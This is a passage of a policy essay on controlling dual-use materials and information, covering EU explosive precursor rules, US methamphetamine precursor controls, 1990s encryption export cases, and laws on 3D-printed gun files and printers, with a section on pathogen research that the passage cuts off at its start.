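Members of the public may not buy or possess restricted precursors above a set concentration. Many of these chemicals have household uses at low concentrations but are much more useful to a bomb-maker at high ones, so a limit can keep most household products on sale. For some, a country may license people to buy a stronger version, up to a second limit. Officials must consider the applicant's background, why they need the chemical, how they will store it, and whether something weaker would do.

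Businesses and farmers can still buy restricted precursors for their work. The seller must check the buyer's identity, trade and intended use, and keep the record for 18 months. Anyone can buy reportable precursors without a licence.

For both groups, sellers must report suspicious transactions to the national authorities within 24 hours. A buyer might raise suspicion by asking for an unusual quantity or failing to give a plausible reason for the purchase. Sellers must also report significant losses and thefts, and online marketplaces have to help detect suspicious sales on their sites.

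These reports are only useful if somebody acts on them. In late 2010 Norwegian customs gave the security service a list of people who had bought chemicals from a Polish online shop. One was Anders Behring Breivik, who killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo the following July and then shot dead 69 others. The official inquiry found that the security service had not followed up the tip in time. The purchase was small and the service could not have known what he was planning, but it had his name because of the control on materials.

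Official assessments of the European rules are mixed. In a 2017 review of the earlier regulation, the European Commission reported that fewer of the chemicals were on the market and that sellers were reporting more suspicious transactions. The preamble to the 2019 regulation says the earlier rules had reduced the threat but had not adequately prevented criminals from getting precursors. By then, attackers had used homemade explosives in Paris, Brussels and Manchester.

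None of this gives a good estimate of how many attacks the rules prevented. More reports could mean that sellers had become more alert or that more people were trying to buy the chemicals. Attacks are rare, so drug markets provide better evidence, with thousands of sales, arrests and hospital admissions every month.

### The 1995 action against methamphetamine suppliers

In the mid-1990s, American methamphetamine producers depended heavily on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, two ingredients in cold and asthma medicines. In 1995, the Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that supplied more than half of the country's methamphetamine precursors.

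In *The War on Drugs* (2009), the economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia compared prices, purity, hospital admissions and arrests before and after the shutdown, mostly using monthly records from California. The sudden change in supply helped them separate its effect from slower trends in drug use. Because their design relies on timing, another event in the same months could have affected the results, but to explain them all it would have had to raise the price, lower the purity and reduce hospital admissions at once.

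| Measure | Change after the shutdown | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell by 35% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
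| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |

The share of arrested people who tested positive for methamphetamine also fell, by 55%. But Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

A temporary effect can still be worth having. If hospital admissions fell by half at once and then recovered in a straight line over 18 months, the average reduction would be 25%, so the action would have prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. Whether this justified the cost depends partly on whether the government could repeat the result. The first action was unusually effective because two companies held so much of the market. Repeating it would be harder in a market with dozens of smaller suppliers.

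### How suppliers and ingredients change

Producers found other sources of the same precursors, and the government extended its controls to more products. Congress tightened the rules on pseudoephedrine in 1996. A federal law passed in March 2006 moved medicines containing pseudoephedrine behind the pharmacy counter and required buyers to show identification and sign a logbook.

Dobkin, Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg found in a 2014 study that state restrictions on these medicines reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by about a third, but they did not find a fall in consumption. Closing home laboratories is still valuable because they cause fires and contaminate houses, but it has little effect on drug use if larger producers elsewhere can supply the same customers.

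Mexico, where many of those larger producers worked, severely restricted pseudoephedrine in the late 2000s, and the producers there switched to methods that didn't need it. By the end of the 2010s, almost all the methamphetamine that the American government tested had been made by these methods, and the drug was cheap and very pure.

Changing suppliers is usually easier than changing ingredients, which may require new equipment and skills. Large drug businesses can pay for these because they expect years of sales. Someone planning a single bombing has less money and less time to practise, so a similar control might work better against him. But he needs only enough material for one attack, while a drug producer needs a continuing supply.

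European lawmakers have tried to account for bomb-makers switching to other chemicals. The 2019 regulation moved two chemicals from the reportable list to the restricted one, and the Commission can add reportable chemicals without a new law. Each addition catches more dangerous purchases but also affects more ordinary customers.

### What lawful buyers pay

Lawful buyers vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so even accurate checks flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a million people buy a chemical each year and 20 of them plan to hurt someone. If sellers report 80% of the dangerous buyers and only 1% of the others, they will report 16 dangerous people and about 10,000 innocent ones. The police would have to investigate roughly 625 innocent buyers for every dangerous one. This may be acceptable if they only check records quickly, but not if they search 10,000 homes.

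Concentration limits avoid many of these checks, because most people can buy the weaker product. The burden falls mainly on people who need the stronger one, such as hobbyists who want a particular fuel for their model aircraft. They may have to apply for a licence, find a substitute or give up the hobby. Shops have to train staff and keep records, and some may decide a product is no longer worth selling.

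The restrictions on pseudoephedrine also affected people with colds, some of whom spent years buying a substitute that probably did nothing for a blocked nose. Many manufacturers had replaced pseudoephedrine with phenylephrine, which they could keep selling from open shelves instead of behind the pharmacy counter. In 2023 advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration unanimously concluded that phenylephrine taken by mouth at the usual dose doesn't work as a decongestant.

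Oregon went further in 2006 by requiring a prescription for pseudoephedrine, which could mean paying for a doctor's appointment to treat a cold. The state dropped the requirement in 2022. By then most methamphetamine came from producers who no longer used cold medicine, so the rule still cost patients about as much but had very little benefit.

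## Encryption code and the export rules of the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only a person with the right key can read it. Someone with a recipe for an explosive still has to buy the ingredients, but someone with the code for an encryption program needs only an ordinary computer, which most people who want the program already own.

For encryption code, the chance of obtaining the means, in the formula from the first section, is close to one. The chance of using them successfully is also close to one, since the computer carries out the encryption. The result therefore depends almost entirely on who has the file. In the 1990s the United States tried to keep such files from leaving the country but let people publish the ideas in them.

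The harm was also unusual. The government feared losing intelligence if foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers used encryption to hide their messages. But the same programs protected credit card numbers and private email, so the great majority of users had lawful reasons to want them.

### Encryption on the Munitions List

The Arms Export Control Act lets the President decide which goods count as "defense articles", and the State Department put them on the United States Munitions List. The list covered tanks, radar systems and body armour, and also software capable of keeping information secret, according to trial judge Richey's opinion in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Exporting any of these required a licence.

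Companies could ask the government to move mass-market software to a less strict list if it met certain criteria, which from 1992 mostly meant limiting the key to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles the number, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many and a 128-bit key about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found a 40-bit key in eight days using spare time on about 120 computers. Intelligence agencies could presumably do it much faster.

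The regulations also excluded information in the "public domain", meaning information that had been published and was generally available to the public. But the State Department said that this exclusion covered only "technical data", meaning information about the items on the list, and it treated encryption software as one of the items. On this reading, an encryption program stayed under control no matter how many people already had a copy.

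### Karn's book and disk

In February 1994 Philip Karn, an American engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier. Part Five prints source code for several encryption methods. Source code is the text that a programmer writes, and a tool called a compiler must translate it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer can run. The department replied in March that it did not control the book's export. A week later Karn asked about a disk containing the code from Part Five, and the department classed the disk as a defense article. The U.S. Department of State (1995) rejected his final appeal in June 1995, and he sued.

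Karn argued that it made no sense to treat the book and the disk differently, because they contained the same information, people abroad could already get it from the book or the internet, and the disk couldn't encrypt anything by itself. Both sides agreed that a user would first have to write instructions for getting messages in and out of the program, then compile everything. The government replied that the disk was still an easier and more reliable starting point. According to the State Department's *Reply Memorandum in Further Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, Karn had conceded that the code was only a few steps from an operating program.

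Richey ruled for the government in March 1996. He held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the executive put on the list. He assumed without deciding that the First Amendment covered the code and its comments, and then applied the intermediate scrutiny test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 Supreme Court case about a man who burned his draft card. Under that test, the government may restrict speech incidentally if it has an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than that purpose requires. Richey thought the rule passed because the government objected to what the disk could help a computer do, not to any idea on it.

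He refused to consider whether one more disk would harm national security, because he regarded that as a foreign policy judgement for the President. But he did say that without the controls, foreign intelligence targets would have more encryption products to choose from. This is probably true, but it doesn't show that any of those targets would have been harder to spy on, because someone with one good encryption program gains little from a second.

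Richey distinguished the disk from the book by relying on Karn's admission that the printed code took more time and effort to use. That was enough because the court only had to decide whether the distinction was rational. The amount of extra time and effort matters more in judging whether the control was worth having.

### PGP and the cost of scanning

In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"). Copies soon reached other countries over the internet, and federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily.

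In 1997 Zimmermann's company exported the code for a new version as a set of books totaling more than 6,000 pages. About 70 volunteers in Europe, coordinated from Norway, spent more than 1,000 hours scanning the pages and correcting the errors. They then put an international version online, where anyone could download it.

The volunteers had to do the thousand hours of scanning only once, so printing the program delayed the first foreign copy but hardly affected later ones. If 10,000 people then downloaded the program, the work averaged out to six minutes per user, and with a million users it averaged out to less than four seconds.

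For shorter programs, even the first copy was easy to make. Daniel Bernstein, whose lawsuit against the same rules is discussed below, had written an encryption program that filled fewer than four printed pages, which a careful typist could have copied in an afternoon.

The medium made some difference to people without technical skills, who would not have scanned a book or found the mistyped character that stopped a program from working. But most of them couldn't have used Karn's disk either, because it also required programming and compiling. They needed a finished program with an installer. The government could have allowed the export of source code and restricted only finished programs, but a skilled person abroad could then have turned the source code into a finished program for everyone else, as the PGP volunteers did.

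The government knew about the problem. When it rewrote the rules in December 1996, it kept the exemption for printed code, but Fletcher (1999) notes in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* that the government reserved the right to restrict print that people could easily scan. Restricting such print would have made the rule more consistent, but some books would then have needed export licenses.

### Bernstein and the right to publish source code

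Bernstein wrote his program, Snuffle, as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He described the method in an academic paper, in source code and in a set of English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish any of them abroad. After he sued, it said in June 1995 that the paper was exempt but the code and the instructions were not.

Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to protest the export rules, which controlled encryption but exempted hash functions. A hash function turns an input into a short output of fixed length and has many uses besides secrecy. Bernstein wanted to show that people could easily build an encryption system out of any of several published hash functions. He left the hash function out of his code, so Snuffle couldn't encrypt anything until somebody added one.

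By 1997 the Commerce Department had taken over the licensing of non-military encryption. Its rules denied encryption software the exemptions available to other software that was publicly available, came from fundamental research or was already on sale abroad. Putting encryption software on a website that foreigners could reach counted as exporting it, unless the publisher took precautions to keep them out. The trial judge, Patel, held that these rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

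A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed 2–1 in May 1999. Fletcher, writing for the majority, reasoned that programmers write source code for other people to read as well as for computers. Cryptographers use it to state their methods precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, and colleagues can compile it to test whether the methods are secure.

The government said that source code was different from a recipe or a manual because it could control a computer without telling the user anything. Fletcher answered that a computer can't run source code until somebody compiles it, and that even if it could, "one drop of direct functionality" would not cancel the protection for the ideas. She pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this shouldn't allow the government to license speech.

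She then turned to the licensing procedure. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which gave them almost unlimited discretion. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The government did not claim that publishing Snuffle would put the country in immediate danger, the argument it had made about the hydrogen bomb article in 1979.

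Judge Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to express ideas, but thought most people who obtain encryption code want to use it rather than read it. He considered the code a tool for building an encryption machine, and thought exporting it was closer to conduct than to speech. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own work, but not that they were invalid for everyone.

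Nelson was probably right about most users, but his argument doesn't help much with someone like Bernstein, who needed to publish the code to explain his research. A licensing office can't release a file for study without also releasing it for use, because the same file serves both purposes.

In September, the court's chief judge, Hug (1999), withdrew that opinion and ordered a rehearing by a larger panel in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government changed the rules before the rehearing could take place, and in April 2000 the appeals court sent the case back to the trial court.

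### Junger, Corley and the level of scrutiny

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), officials drew much the same distinction as in Karn's case. They let Junger export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but said the electronic version would need a licence if it contained controlled software. The trial judge upheld the rules because he thought encryption code was "inherently functional" and people exported it mainly to transfer that function.

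The appeals court reversed this in April 2000. Its chief judge, Martin, compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code and that courts should consider what the code does when deciding whether a restriction is justified. The right test was intermediate scrutiny, as in Karn's case. But the government had relaxed the rules that January, so the court sent *Junger v. Daley* back to the trial court without deciding whether they met that test.

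*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) was about a different law. Eric Corley ran a hacker magazine and had posted both source and object code for a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs. Film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans trafficking in such tools. In summarising the decision, Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, explains that the Second Circuit asked who was communicating with whom:

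- A programmer giving commands to a computer is not speaking in the constitutional sense.
- A program that communicates with its user may or may not be speech, and a user's click to set it running doesn't make it so.
- A programmer sharing code with another programmer is presumably speaking, even in object code, because a trained person can learn something from it.

Corley's code therefore had some protection. But the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban, because the law targeted the code's ability to make a computer unlock a DVD.

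| Case | What the person wanted to share | Does the First Amendment cover it? | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karn (1996) | Source code on a disk | Assumed | Intermediate scrutiny | Rules upheld |
| Bernstein (1999, withdrawn) | Source code and instructions | Yes, as cryptographers use it | Prior restraint | Licensing struck down |
| Junger (2000) | Source code on a website | Yes | Intermediate scrutiny | Sent back undecided |
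| Corley (2001) | Source and object code online | Yes, between programmers | Intermediate scrutiny | Ban upheld |

These cases protected code less than their common summary, "code is speech", suggests. Bernstein won because of how the licensing worked, and the government might have fixed much of the problem by adding clear criteria, deadlines and a right to go to court. Corley lost even though his code counted as speech. In a ruling on gun files, Krause reads the cases more narrowly still and requires proof of expressive use. The distinction between source and object code also gives little guidance on files that nobody writes or reads line by line, such as AI model weights.

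### How the government relaxed the rules

President Clinton moved control of most encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department at the end of 1996. Companies could then export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. In 1998 the government dropped that condition for 56-bit products and allowed exports of stronger ones for banks and some other industries.

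The January 2000 rules went much further, allowing companies to sell retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single government review. Anyone could post publicly available source code online after notifying the government, without waiting for permission. This gave published encryption code something close to the exclusion from the export rules that other published information already had.

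The lawsuits probably contributed to the government's decision to loosen the export rules, but it was also under pressure from software companies that were losing foreign customers. It announced the change in September 1999, two weeks before the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear Bernstein's case.

### Whether the controls failed or only delayed encryption

Critics usually say that the controls failed because strong encryption was available abroad the whole time. Anyone willing to look for it could get it. PGP had spread by 1991, foreign programmers could read the published methods, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted about 800 encryption products made outside the United States.

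But most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser or email program, and in the 1990s a few American companies made most of that software. Netscape, for instance, offered a 128-bit browser to Americans and a 40-bit version to most foreigners. The controls had more effect on these companies than on Karn or Bernstein, because a large company couldn't quietly ignore a licence requirement and its choices affected millions of people.

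Suppose the government wants to read the messages of 1,000 people abroad, and 100 of them would seek out strong encryption. The other 900 use whatever their software provides. With the export rules in force, the government can still read the messages of the 900, even though PGP is free online. Without the rules, it may be unable to read any of the 1,000 people's messages. PGP's availability therefore doesn't show that the controls failed. If the 100 include most of the dangerous people, though, the controls protect much less than they appear to here.

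We don't know how much the export controls achieved, because the agencies that could have measured it don't publish what they were able to read. The controls most likely delayed strong encryption by several years for ordinary foreign users and did little against governments and criminals who took security seriously. The delay came mostly from restricting finished products, and restricting source code that was already in print probably added very little.

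The delay left foreign users with weaker protection against thieves as well as against American intelligence. Fletcher also found evidence that some people in the field were censoring themselves, and cited a 1996 National Research Council report in which software vendors said they avoided criticising the regulators who decided their export applications. Some of the technical damage outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys designed for 1990s exports, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

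## Gun design files and 3D printers

To make a gun from a design file, a person needs a computer, a 3D printer, plastic, usually some other parts, and the patience to assemble them. This gives governments more places to intervene than they had with encryption. But 3D printers are general-purpose machines and are now common. Police1's *N.Y. bill would require 3-D printers to be sold with tech* gives an estimate of over 3 million printers worldwide, up from about 30,000 in 2012.

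A gun made at home usually has no serial number, and its maker avoids the background check that a licensed American dealer must carry out. American police sent about 1,600 suspected homemade guns to the federal firearms agency for tracing in 2017 and about 27,500 in 2023. These "ghost guns" include ones assembled from kits, so the figures don't show how many were 3D-printed. Part of the rise is due to better reporting.

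### From a design file to a finished part

A designer draws a part in computer-aided design (CAD) software, which stores it as an editable three-dimensional model. The designer often exports the model to a simpler file that describes only its surface, usually as a mesh of small triangles in a format called STL. A program called a slicer then divides the shape into thin layers and writes instructions for a particular printer, setting where it moves and how much plastic it lays down. The printer builds the part layer by layer, and the user cleans and assembles the result.

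An engineer can open a gun's CAD model, study it and alter it. Software then converts the model into printer instructions, which may run to hundreds of thousands of lines of movements and which hardly anyone reads.

American states now intervene at three places in this chain:

| Where the law intervenes | New Jersey | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributing files | A crime to send them to an unlicensed person in the state | A felony without both a gunsmith's and a federal firearms licence | Wider criminal liability since January 2026 |
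| Making the weapon | A crime to print a gun or component without a manufacturer's licence | A felony to make a ghost gun or a major component | Unfinished parts need serial numbers and background checks |
| The printer | No rule in the 2018 law | No sales without blocking technology, once rules are in force | A bill, AB 2047, still pending in mid-2026 |

Farrar's *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* describes the New York offences, and Long Island Business summarises the California rules on files and parts.

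### New Jersey's law on distributing files

Defense Distributed is a Texas company that publishes gun design files. Its best-known design is the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. In 2013 the State Department made the company take its files down under the same export controls it had used against encryption. The company sued, and in 2018 the department settled and agreed to let it publish.

That July, New Jersey's attorney general sent the company a letter threatening to sue unless it stopped publishing the files for New Jersey residents by 1 August. The company took the files off its website, then spent the next few months mailing them to customers on USB drives and memory cards.

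In November 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute computer-aided design files or other electronic instructions that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun, a magazine or a component. The ban applies to distribution to anyone in New Jersey who isn't a registered or licensed manufacturer. Distributing includes selling, sharing, displaying and advertising, whether or not for profit, and the offence carries five to ten years in prison. A printed book of blueprints probably falls outside the law, because the law covers only instructions stored and displayed electronically as a digital model. The State Department had made much the same distinction between paper and disk in Philip Karn's case.

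Because of the law, the company has screened its customers since 2020 and refused files to people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. But its lawyers say that people downloaded the earlier releases millions of times. The screening therefore limits who can get new copies from this one publisher, but doesn't affect the copies already downloaded.

### What the Third Circuit decided

Defense Distributed and a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, argued that the law violated their freedom of speech. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2023, and the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed the dismissal on 12 February 2026 in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*.

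Krause, writing for the panel, first asked whether the First Amendment applies to the code. A court must consider whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict the code only if the amendment applies. The panel held that the amendment does not cover purely functional code, which has no expressive purpose, use or intent. Anyone claiming the amendment's protection must show that the law restricts a use of the code that communicates ideas.

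Krause compared writing purely functional code to building a car engine. She thought that a blanket rule that "code is speech" would cast doubt on laws against spreading viruses and ransomware. She also rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison, in Junger's case, between source code and a musical score. She reasoned that playing or composing music is always expressive, but code can make a machine do something without expressing anything. She added that an action isn't speech just because someone could learn from it, giving the example that robbing a bank might be an excellent way to teach bank robbery.

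The company also argued that its files were protected as information. Krause replied that courts have denied First Amendment protection to navigational charts, which convey information but which people use more like a compass than a book.

The panel called for a case-by-case test that takes account of:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it in context
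- who is communicating through it, and with whom or what
- what the code is for
- what it communicates, if anything.

Some cases under this test look fairly easy. An engineer who sends a colleague an editable model to discuss its design is communicating with a person, while a customer who loads printer instructions without reading them is only operating a machine. But a public website gives both the same download, and Krause did not say how to weigh one use against the other. Bernstein's case raised a similar difficulty about encryption code.

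Defense Distributed lost because its complaint lacked necessary details. The complaint listed file formats but didn't identify which files the law restricted, and some, such as text files about federal gun laws, clearly weren't restricted. It also claimed that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but didn't explain what any particular file communicated. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add these details, and the company declined.

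The panel therefore never decided whether the files for the Liberator are speech, or whether New Jersey could justify restricting them if they are. It also left open how CAD files fit the older distinction between source and object code. *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026) reports a holding that pure code is unprotected because it isn't expressive. That account goes further than the panel did, since Krause accepted that some code is expressive and deserves protection.

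Cody Wilson, the founder of Defense Distributed, told Courthouse News that the court was deliberately avoiding the question. But his company had the files and could have explained what was in them. The panel's demand for detail would be harder to justify if it were directed at a hobbyist with no lawyer or technical expert.

The panel rejected two other claims. The company argued that the phrase "may be used" was too vague, because a file that one programmer can use may be useless to another. Krause answered that the test was whether the file can program a printer to make a gun, a factual question that juries can decide. The Second Amendment claim failed because nobody said the law had stopped them from printing a gun.

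### The petition to the Supreme Court

The plaintiffs asked the Third Circuit to rehear the case, and it refused on 10 April. They petitioned the US Supreme Court in August (No. 26-184).

In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Blackman and Flores (2026) present the dispute as one about when courts should consider what code does. In Junger's case, the Sixth Circuit considered this only after accepting that code is speech. The Third Circuit considers it at the start, so a publisher can lose before the government has to justify anything. They argue that under that approach, people who work with unfamiliar file formats would have to write an expert technical account just to get into court.

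They also point out that the files don't run by themselves, because printing a gun takes other software, materials and human judgement. But no program runs until somebody starts it, and under the ruling in Corley's case, needing a user's click doesn't make a program speech. Making a gun from a file takes more than a click, so the gun files fall somewhere between a finished program and a set of plans.

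Winning on this point wouldn't necessarily get the files into New Jersey, as Corley's defeat suggests. But the state would have to show why it needs the law and why a narrower one wouldn't be enough.

The petition also raises a procedural question about the transfer of the case. The plaintiffs first sued in Texas, and a judge there moved their claims against New Jersey's attorney general to New Jersey. The Fifth Circuit held that the judge shouldn't have moved them and had him ask for the case back, but the New Jersey court refused. The Supreme Court could decide the transfer question and leave the First Amendment for later.

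New Jersey initially waived its right to respond, but on 24 September the Supreme Court asked it to respond anyway. Edwards notes that such a request takes only one interested justice. The Court's docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that the state filed its opposition on 25 November. The docket listed no decision on whether to hear the case.

Blackman and Flores report that a federal trial court in Florida adopted the test two weeks after the ruling and denied the plaintiff, CTRLPew, temporary relief because its complaint also lacked the necessary facts.

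### Restricting the making of guns

A state that wants to avoid arguments about speech can punish people for making the weapon. PBS's *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns* reports that about a third of US states had already acted against homemade guns without serial numbers. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that treats some gun kits like finished guns.

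These laws face a different constitutional objection. In September 2026 a federal judge held that Delaware's ban on unfinished frames and receivers, the parts that hold a gun's working mechanism, violated the Second Amendment. The state asked her to reconsider, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gun-Rights Group Asks Judge To Stick With Ruling*. Because Americans have a constitutional right to keep guns, unlike plutonium or concentrated fertiliser, moving gun controls from information to physical objects replaces one constitutional dispute with another.

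A ban on making guns is also hard to enforce in a private home. The police usually learn of a homemade gun only after they recover it, when it may already have been used in a crime. The main attraction of a printer that blocks gun designs is that it could stop the gun from being made.

### New York's rules for printers

New York became the first state to pass such a requirement, as part of its 2026–27 budget. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) defines "blocking technology" as hardware or software that can keep a printer from starting a job until a detection algorithm has checked whether the file could produce a gun or an illegal gun part. The algorithm can examine an STL file, another design file or the printer's instructions.

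The law covers 3D printers that print in plastic, as well as the computer-controlled machines that many workshops use to cut shapes out of solid blocks of metal or wood. The illegal parts include unfinished frames and devices that convert a semi-automatic pistol into a machine gun.

State agencies and the State University of New York must convene a working group of experts in 3D printing, artificial intelligence, digital security, gun regulation and product safety. The group will recommend minimum standards for technology that blocks gun printing. If it decides that blocking isn't technologically feasible, the state doesn't have to issue rules until the group decides that it is.

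The timetable has four stages:

- The state convenes the group within 90 days of the law taking effect.
- The group makes its recommendations within a year of convening.
- The state issues rules within nine months of receiving them.
- The sales ban begins one year after the state issues the rules.

If every stage takes the full time allowed, the ban would begin about three years after late May 2026, around the middle of 2029, which fits Farrar's date of 2029 for the rollout. The group and the state could finish sooner, but the final year is fixed, so the ban could begin no earlier than mid-2027. A finding that blocking isn't feasible would postpone the ban indefinitely.

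A separate section, the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), prohibits selling or delivering a printer without blocking technology, but doesn't require people to change the printers they already own. The attorney general can go to court to stop illegal sales, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue. Members of the gun industry face a penalty of $5,000 per product, but this penalty probably won't apply to an ordinary electronics shop. A buyer with both a state gunsmith's licence and a federal firearms licence can get an unrestricted printer with the attorney general's written permission.

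New York may also build a library of gun files, including scans of seized weapons, to help companies develop the algorithms. The state would collect files that it wants to keep from the public and give managed access only to printer makers, software vendors with relevant experience and certain experts. Safeguards would apply, and users would be banned from passing the files on.

### California's measures

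California's bill, AB 2047, would impose a similar requirement and have the state keep a list of approved printer models. Fortune (2026) reported in June that supporters were still pushing for blocking technology there, after New York had passed its law. Farrar expects the two states together would pressure manufacturers into including the technology everywhere. That would extend its reach well beyond New York, but also burden people whose states never voted for it.

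Californian authorities have also targeted companies that sell printing materials. Plastic filament has too many lawful uses to restrict like an explosives precursor. San Diego County instead sued a filament maker over its marketing ties to printed guns (Edwards, *San Diego County Sues Filament Maker Over Its 2A Ties*, October 2026).

### Why banknotes are easier to recognise

Manufacturers have blocked certain uses of general-purpose machines before. Many colour copiers, for example, won't copy banknotes. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, worked out that one copier checked for a pattern of five small rings that appears on euro notes and many others. A group of central banks also developed software to detect banknote images, which companies such as Adobe voluntarily included in image-editing programs. The banks say the software can't track what people do with their computers.

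Gun parts are a much harder target:

| | Banknotes | Gun parts |
|---|---|---|
| Who designs the original | A central bank, which can add marks for machines to find | Many designers, who have no reason to add marks |
| What a copy has to do | Look like the original | Work |
| What software must recognise | A limited set of published images | A growing set of shapes, including ones nobody has seen before |
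| Lawful lookalikes | Very few | Pipes, hooks and many other ordinary objects |

Gun parts are harder for software to detect than forged banknotes, which have to look like real ones, because a gun maker can change how a part looks as long as it still works. Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* calls reliable detection essentially impossible for this reason. This may be too pessimistic about parts that have to fit a factory-made gun, such as pistol converters, because the gun fixes some of their dimensions, which probably makes them easier for software to recognize.

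Banknotes are easier to detect than gun parts, yet detection hasn't stopped people from forging money at home. The US Secret Service reported that inkjet and laser printers produced nearly 60% of the counterfeit money it recovered in the country in 2013, up from less than 1% in 1995. Printers became much cheaper and better over those years, so there might have been even more forgeries without detection.

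### Accuracy, surveillance and open-source printers

Because people can alter the shapes, the designers of a detection algorithm must decide how close a match has to be. As an invented example, suppose New Yorkers run 10 million print jobs a year, of which 1,000 are gun parts, 800 from known files and 200 from new or altered ones.

| Invented setting | Known files blocked | New or altered files blocked | Innocent jobs blocked |
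|---|---|---|---|
| Close match needed | 760 of 800 | 20 of 200 | About 1,000 |
| Loose match enough | 792 of 800 | 120 of 200 | About 100,000 |

Moving to the looser setting blocks another 132 gun jobs but also blocks about 99,000 more harmless ones, or 750 for each additional gun job. A false match might be tolerable for a hobbyist, who may only lose an afternoon. It would be much worse if a hospital needed the part that day, or if the printer also reported the user to the police.

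New York's two sections on printers don't require such a report, or require the printer to keep a record. But the software must check every print job. If it runs on the printer, the file doesn't have to be sent anywhere else, although a cheap printer may not have enough computing power. If a company runs it remotely, the company could see everything its customers print. The working group's choice between these designs will probably matter more for privacy than anything now in the law.

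Farrar also reports a worry that governments or companies could later use the same system to block protest symbols, spare parts or models of copyrighted characters. New York has no plans to do this. But once printers check every file against a list, adding to the list is much easier than building the system was.

Open-source printers create a more immediate problem because many hobbyist machines run software that anyone may read and change, and some people build the machine itself from parts. If the state's standards let owners replace the software, people with technical skill can remove the block. If the standards forbid this, manufacturers may have to stop selling open machines in New York, and users will lose the ability to repair and improve them. The working group must choose between these options because it has to recommend safeguards against circumvention. Techdirt's *New York’s New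 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* warned that schools, libraries and small businesses would bear much of the cost.

Gun-rights groups say that determined makers will find a way around the block, and they are probably right. Supporters mostly reply that it doesn't have to stop everyone. Farrar reports that they are counting on the extra effort to discourage most people who would otherwise print a gun. In *New York Shuts Down the Plastic Pipeline*, Students Demand Action, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, presents the measure as stopping illegal guns at their source, including a printer in someone's living room.

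The friction argument is strongest for a teenager who finds a file and prints it on a family machine on impulse. It is weaker for someone who prints parts to sell, because one unrestricted printer can supply many customers, which can make it worth the effort to get. Older machines will also remain in use for years after any ban begins. How much the law achieves depends largely on which group makes most of the printed guns used in crimes, and the national tracing figures don't separate the two.

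## Pathogen research and made-to-order DNA

Pathogens are harder to keep track of than plutonium because they multiply. A laboratory can grow a large stock from a trace of virus, and a thief who takes a drop may leave the inventory looking unchanged. Governments therefore control who may hold the most dangerous pathogens. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program does this. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that no other overarching federal biosafety law carries enforceable penalties, and that the programme covers only certain agents and toxins.

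A pathogen's genome is also information. Scientists have published the genomes of many dangerous viruses, and companies make DNA to order from a text file. Someone who can't get a sample of a virus might try to build it, though this takes considerable skill. Governments have tried to make this harder by withholding research findings and checking DNA orders.

### The two bird flu papers

H5N1 is a type of bird flu that people occasionally catch from poultry. By early 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed about 600 human cases, and nearly 60% of those patients had died. The virus hardly ever passed from one person to another.

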